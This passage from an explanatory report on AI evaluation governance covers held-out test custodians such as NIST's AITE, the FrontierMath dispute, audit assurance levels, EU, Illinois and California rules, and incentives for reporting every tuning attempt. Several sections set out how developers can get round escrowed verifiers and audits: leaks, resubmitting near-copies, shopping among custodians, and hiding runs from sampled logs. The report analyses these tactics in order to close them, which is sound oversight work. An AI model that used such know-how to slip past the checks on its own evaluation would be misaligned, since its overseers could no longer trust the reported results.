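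Even so, it was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. NIST's AI centre has also agreed to do joint research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

### Tests that a government agency keeps

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment.

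AITE started with three tests. Models interpret measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that confine electrons) in 641 trials, images of human genome data in 10,000 trials, and pictures of possible public emergencies in 3,000 trials. NIST's *AITE Overview* says NIST will post results for every submitted system under the submitting organisation's name, which would make a bad result harder to hide than in Google's pilot.

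At launch, the programme had results from only one example model, so there is no record yet of how developers behave in it. The overview does not state how often a developer may resubmit. Because the tests are meant to stay in use, each round of results would make them more like development tests if resubmissions were not limited. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. For the warehouse team, an agency with AITE's rules would be a plausible custodian, but someone would first have to give the agency an independent world model.

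NIST's AI centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy head stresses that the models had never seen the questions. Scale has since used the questions to evaluate about 30 models. An evaluator who sends secret questions through a developer's ordinary online service reveals them all to the developer's computers, and has to trust the developer not to keep them. Google's pilot tried to make that trust unnecessary.

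### A test set that its author sealed

Researchers can also restrict their own access to test data. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of whether neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow organise what they learn around physical quantities. In the last two, only the final evaluation script could load the test data, and only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified. Modgil also recorded the hash of every trained network before opening the data, and opened each test set once.

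Modgil then judged the hypotheses by the plan's criteria. The data did not support the first hypothesis and only partly supported the other two. In the third study, a method worked in three of five new training runs when the plan required four, and Modgil reported the shortfall. A researcher free to try a sixth run might easily have reached four.

This protects well against self-deception, but outsiders have to trust Modgil, who wrote the lock and could have removed it or generated more data from the same simulator. Any faults in that simulator would also affect the sealed data. During development, a wrong sign in one term of the flow equations would have passed the solver's original tests, and Modgil added three tests to catch it. If the wrong sign had stayed in, it would have affected both the training data and the sealed data.

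### The FrontierMath dispute

The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, concerned its custodian, the research institute Epoch AI, which built it with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, far more than earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding only around then, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it.

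OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch also acknowledged that it should have been more open with its contributors, and began setting aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Critics did not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But a promise not to train on a test still allows a developer to score several versions of a model on it and release the best one. A verifier is held out only if the developer uses it for neither training nor selection. An auditor should therefore ask who had access to the test and when, as well as whether anyone trained on it.

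### How developers get round an escrow

Leaks are the simplest threat. An engineer might leave the team that built the held-out world model and join the warehouse company, or a supplier might sell both sides the same measurements. The custodian can limit access to the verifier, record each time someone opens it, and bar the verifier's builders from working for the developers it tests. The custodian can also keep a second verifier in reserve. If a controller scores much higher on the verifier in use than on the reserve, someone should check for a leak, although the reserve may just be harder. Scoring older controllers on both would help show which explanation is right.

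A custodian who depends on developers for income may choose an easy verifier, accept a weak excuse for a rerun or delay an embarrassing result, even if nobody offers a bribe. A custodian known for failing controllers will attract fewer customers. A fixed fee paid before the run removes part of this incentive. The custodian should also publish who pays it and what share of candidates pass. An auditor can submit a reference controller with a known fault, without saying that it is a test, to see whether the custodian fails it.

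A developer can also abandon a candidate after a bad result. The warehouse team might withdraw the controller, change one setting by 1 percent and submit it under a new name. The new version has a different hash, so the custodian should count attempts by developer and product. It should also compare how candidates behave and flag near-copies. AsPredicted, a registration site that Thomas and colleagues mention, also flags and blocks near-duplicate plans. If the custodian has announced the first run, its public record will show either a failure or a run with no result, and the auditor can ask about either.

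Choosing among custodians can defeat the system even if every custodian is honest. Suppose five custodians hold verifiers with independent errors, and the team privately submits its best-of-100 controller to all of them. Each verifier would give it a score of 1.77 on average, but the highest of the five scores would average about 2.9. Publishing only that score would restore about two thirds of the inflation that the held-out verifiers were supposed to remove. If all five scores were published, their mean would still be correct on average, at 1.77, and much more precise than a single score.

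A regulator could prevent this by assigning a custodian at random, or by accepting a result only if the developer named the custodian in a public register before the run. Custodians could also record every submission in a shared log, so that an auditor who receives one favourable report can look up the other four.

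## Who could enforce these controls, and at what cost?

Customers and the operators of verifier services could already enforce many of these controls by refusing scores that come without a full record of attempts. Regulators have stronger powers, but the main AI laws of the EU, Illinois and California do not expressly require developers to count verifier queries or record every discarded candidate.

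### What each enforcer can see, demand and punish

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can demand | How it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety staff | Every run on company machines, if managers allow it | A plan and a log before release | Object, or block the release if they have that authority |
| Paid auditor | What the contract or the law opens to it | Missing records, in return for a clean report | Qualify the report or resign |
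| Embedded outside evaluator | Daily work, including abandoned experiments, if the terms allow it | Explanations while the work is going on | Report to whomever the terms name |
| Standards body | Usually no company records | A common format for plans and logs | Withdraw a certificate or an auditor's accreditation |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it inspect | Records, under legal compulsion | Fine the developer or ban the product |
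| Customer | What the contract covers | Signed scores and a full count | Refuse to buy |
| Insurer | The application, and later the claims | Logs as a condition of cover | Raise the premium or refuse cover |

The people who know about hidden attempts seldom have the power to punish those who hid them. The warehouse team's safety engineer may know that the team tried 400 controllers and reported only one, but works for the manager who wants the contract. A regulator could fine the company but may never hear about the unreported attempts.

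A supermarket chain that buys 500 robots has the bargaining power to insist on seeing the verifier service's complete list of submissions, while a small warehouse that buys two probably doesn't.

An insurer would learn the true risk from claims, but only after the robots had hit people. If 500 robots each work two shifts a day, they complete 365,000 shifts a year. A collision risk of 1 in 10,000 per shift would produce about 37 collisions, while the true risk in the earlier best-of-100 example, 1 in 2,900, would produce about 126. The insurer would notice the difference within a year.

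### What the AI Assurance Levels let an auditor see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. A higher level gives the auditor more access and lets outsiders rely more on the conclusion. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level and duration | Records open to the auditor | What could stay hidden | Cost |
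|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several model versions, a few internal documents, written statements about training | Anything the developer deliberately conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, months or longer | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use | Undisclosed runs, long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, several years | Detailed logs and computing accounts, with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Runs below the agreed size, deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
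| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, backed by hardware attestation | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can examine logs, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to catch developers who report only their favourable evaluations. The definitions don't mention verifier queries, but a testing log would normally include them if the developer records them. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the warehouse team ran 399 attempts on a rented machine, the sampled logs would not show them.

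If the verifier service numbers every submission consecutively, an auditor can estimate the total from a random sample of logs. With 400 submissions and a sample of 20, the highest number in the sample would be about 382 on average. The estimate fails if the developer chooses the sample or restarts the numbering.

AAL-3 would detect undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but this helps little when a team can tune its controller on one workstation. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels infeasible today and recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage works at AVERI, the audit non-profit in Google's double-blind pilot, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

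The paper also recommends that auditors preregister their evaluation protocols, fixing the questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results. None of the four levels requires this. The recommendation covers only the auditor's own tests, so an auditor could follow it fully while testing a controller that the team had picked from 400.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on developers for income have the same reason to be lenient as a custodian does. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. At 15 percent, an audit firm would need at least seven clients of equal size, which is a lot in an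 industry with few leading developers.

The money could instead come from insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy. Insurers look attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work and do not recommend a particular one.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The first, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the bill covers, and the agency can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not have interests that would impair their independence.

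An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban during the audit. It does not mention any duty for developers to record experiments, before or after the final model.

The second bill, SB 813, deals with the standards auditors apply. A California State Assembly analysis, written before the bill became law, describes a state commission that would publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. Such a commission could make a count of attempts part of every audit, but the analysis does not list this among its duties.

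### Laws that bind developers

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring records of experiments. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime. These logs would help an inspector reconstruct an accident, but they do not record tuning. Annex IV, which lists the required technical documentation, also covers development. The documentation must describe how the developer built and tested the system, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports. Annex IV does not state whether these must include tests of discarded candidates or the number of candidates discarded.

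National inspectors can demand this documentation, the data used for training and testing and, under stricter conditions, the source code. But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models, but the code does not define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes three levels of access, the higher ones including more information about the model and its development. Evaluators often get much less. The UK's AI Security Institute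 and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and similar laws in California and New York. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models exceed that computing threshold now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

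The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risks, which include following its own published safety framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for this check. If the developer had committed in its framework to logging every evaluation, the auditor could ask to see the log. But the act doesn't require that commitment, and it doesn't explicitly require the developer to log or count experiments before the final model. The act would not cover the warehouse robot, because it defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

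### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). An external auditor might ask about discarded experiments, but a general commitment to have an auditor does not oblige a company to show them.

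Anthropic has committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match this (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Brundage and colleagues describe embedded auditors who see as much as ordinary employees. US regulators use this arrangement for the largest financial institutions and for nuclear plants.

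Evaluators with that access could watch the developer choose among candidates before a final model exists, which they could not do by auditing the finished product. Whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators can do this depends on the terms each company gives them. Either company could also withdraw its pledge.

### Costs and objections

Developers can reasonably object that a complete experiment log reveals trade secrets. A list of 399 failed designs could save a competitor months of work. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, and think these can probably control the risk. They base this view on practice in other industries, not on measured leaks from AI evaluations.

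Illinois allows developers to impose similar restrictions. They can make auditors read documents on the premises and limit copying and note-taking. The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act gives it no explicit right to the full report.

An auditor who only wants to correct for selection needs just the number of attempts and their scores. The team can log hashes in place of the prompts and code, and would have to reveal the originals only for the winning entry and a few others that the auditor picks at random.

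A query cap can also delay repairs. Suppose a warehouse robot starts braking late after its developer has used all its queries. The developer should be able to install a repair immediately, but the repaired robot should not keep the old certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a significant change flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. The warehouse could run the repaired robot at walking pace in the meantime. The custodian could reserve a few queries for emergencies and publish how often each developer uses them, because a team might otherwise describe ordinary tuning as an emergency.

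Audits can become a formality. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed its framework, even if the framework didn't cover discarded candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of US public companies. It could have a second auditor repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. That would catch careless auditors, but the second auditor would also miss the discarded candidates unless the standards required a count of them.

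The burden falls hardest on small teams. A $300,000 audit could cost a five-person robotics firm more than all its other testing, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some start-ups might abandon products instead. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting companies below its revenue limit, but the exemption also covers small firms whose robots could be dangerous.

The controls themselves can be much cheaper than an audit. Hashing a plan costs almost nothing, and a verifier service can count submissions automatically. A regulator could audit one product in ten at random and spread the cost through a levy. At $300,000 per audit, that averages $30,000 per product. But with a 10 percent chance of an audit, a penalty deters cheating only if it is more than ten times what the developer gains by cheating.

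Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern about the time company staff need to prepare the access and answer the evaluators' questions. They suggest standard contract terms and one employee to coordinate each evaluation.

The assurance firm that spoke to PRML's developer objected instead that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. This answers one problem well, because the AI developer can't quietly lower the pass mark if the firm keeps the plan. But the plan normally starts when the developer hands over a finished candidate, so it doesn't cover the tuning that produced that candidate. Outsiders also have to trust a firm that the developer pays. The firm could address both concerns cheaply by publishing the plan's hash before the test and requiring a signed count of earlier attempts.

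### Why an honest count looks bad

Suppose two warehouse teams each try 400 controllers and submit the best, but one team reports all 400 attempts and the other reports only a single attempt. In the normal model, each winning controller scores about 4.20 on average, and half of that score is error.

An auditor who corrects for the lead expected from luck alone subtracts 2.97 points from the honest team's score, leaving 1.23. The other team keeps its 4.20, because a single attempt needs no correction. Each point halves the collision risk, so the honest team's robot looks almost eight times as dangerous, although the two robots are equally safe on average.

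A team that stopped after one attempt would usually have a worse robot than a team that made 400. Customers may still make the same mistake without any calculation, because 400 attempts can look like incompetence or cheating.

### Making a full record pay

Shrinking the winning score towards the average, as described earlier, is a fairer correction and leaves the honest team with about 2.10 points. The auditor needs the other 399 scores to do this, so a team that hides them cannot expect the same correction.

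Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The auditor could assume 1,000 attempts unless an independent record showed fewer. A team without such a record would then keep 0.96 points, slightly less than the 1.23 the honest team keeps under the harsher correction, because the gain expected from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. But if the honest team gets the fairer correction, its estimated risk is less than half that of the team without a record.

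Customers and regulators could go further and reject unlogged results. This would give developers a strong reason to use the official log, and a team whose logging failed by accident could repeat the evaluation. But it would not expose tuning against a surrogate for the verifier.

Penalties for omissions work best when the developer has to sign a statement giving a specific number that can be checked against a server record. The Illinois act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It does not address whether leaving out failed attempts makes a statement misleading.

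The fines are also small. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue limit, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $100,000, and a valuable contract could easily be worth more. The EU AI Act allows larger fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. These can reach €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

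Employees are often the only people who can reveal a run that was left out of the experiment log. The Illinois act forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of it or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. California's earlier frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also protects whistleblowers.

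The Illinois protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only runs tuning scripts may not be covered, although the state's general whistleblower law may still apply. Hiding 399 attempts from a customer would not necessarily violate the act, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. A law meant to expose hidden tuning would have to cover anyone who runs or sees the experiments, including contractors, and make reporting a false number of attempts a violation in itself.

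For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would also reward people who disclose unaccounted-for computing. Rewards are most likely to work when several people know about the hidden runs. If one engineer ran all 400 attempts alone over a weekend, nobody else may know enough to report them.
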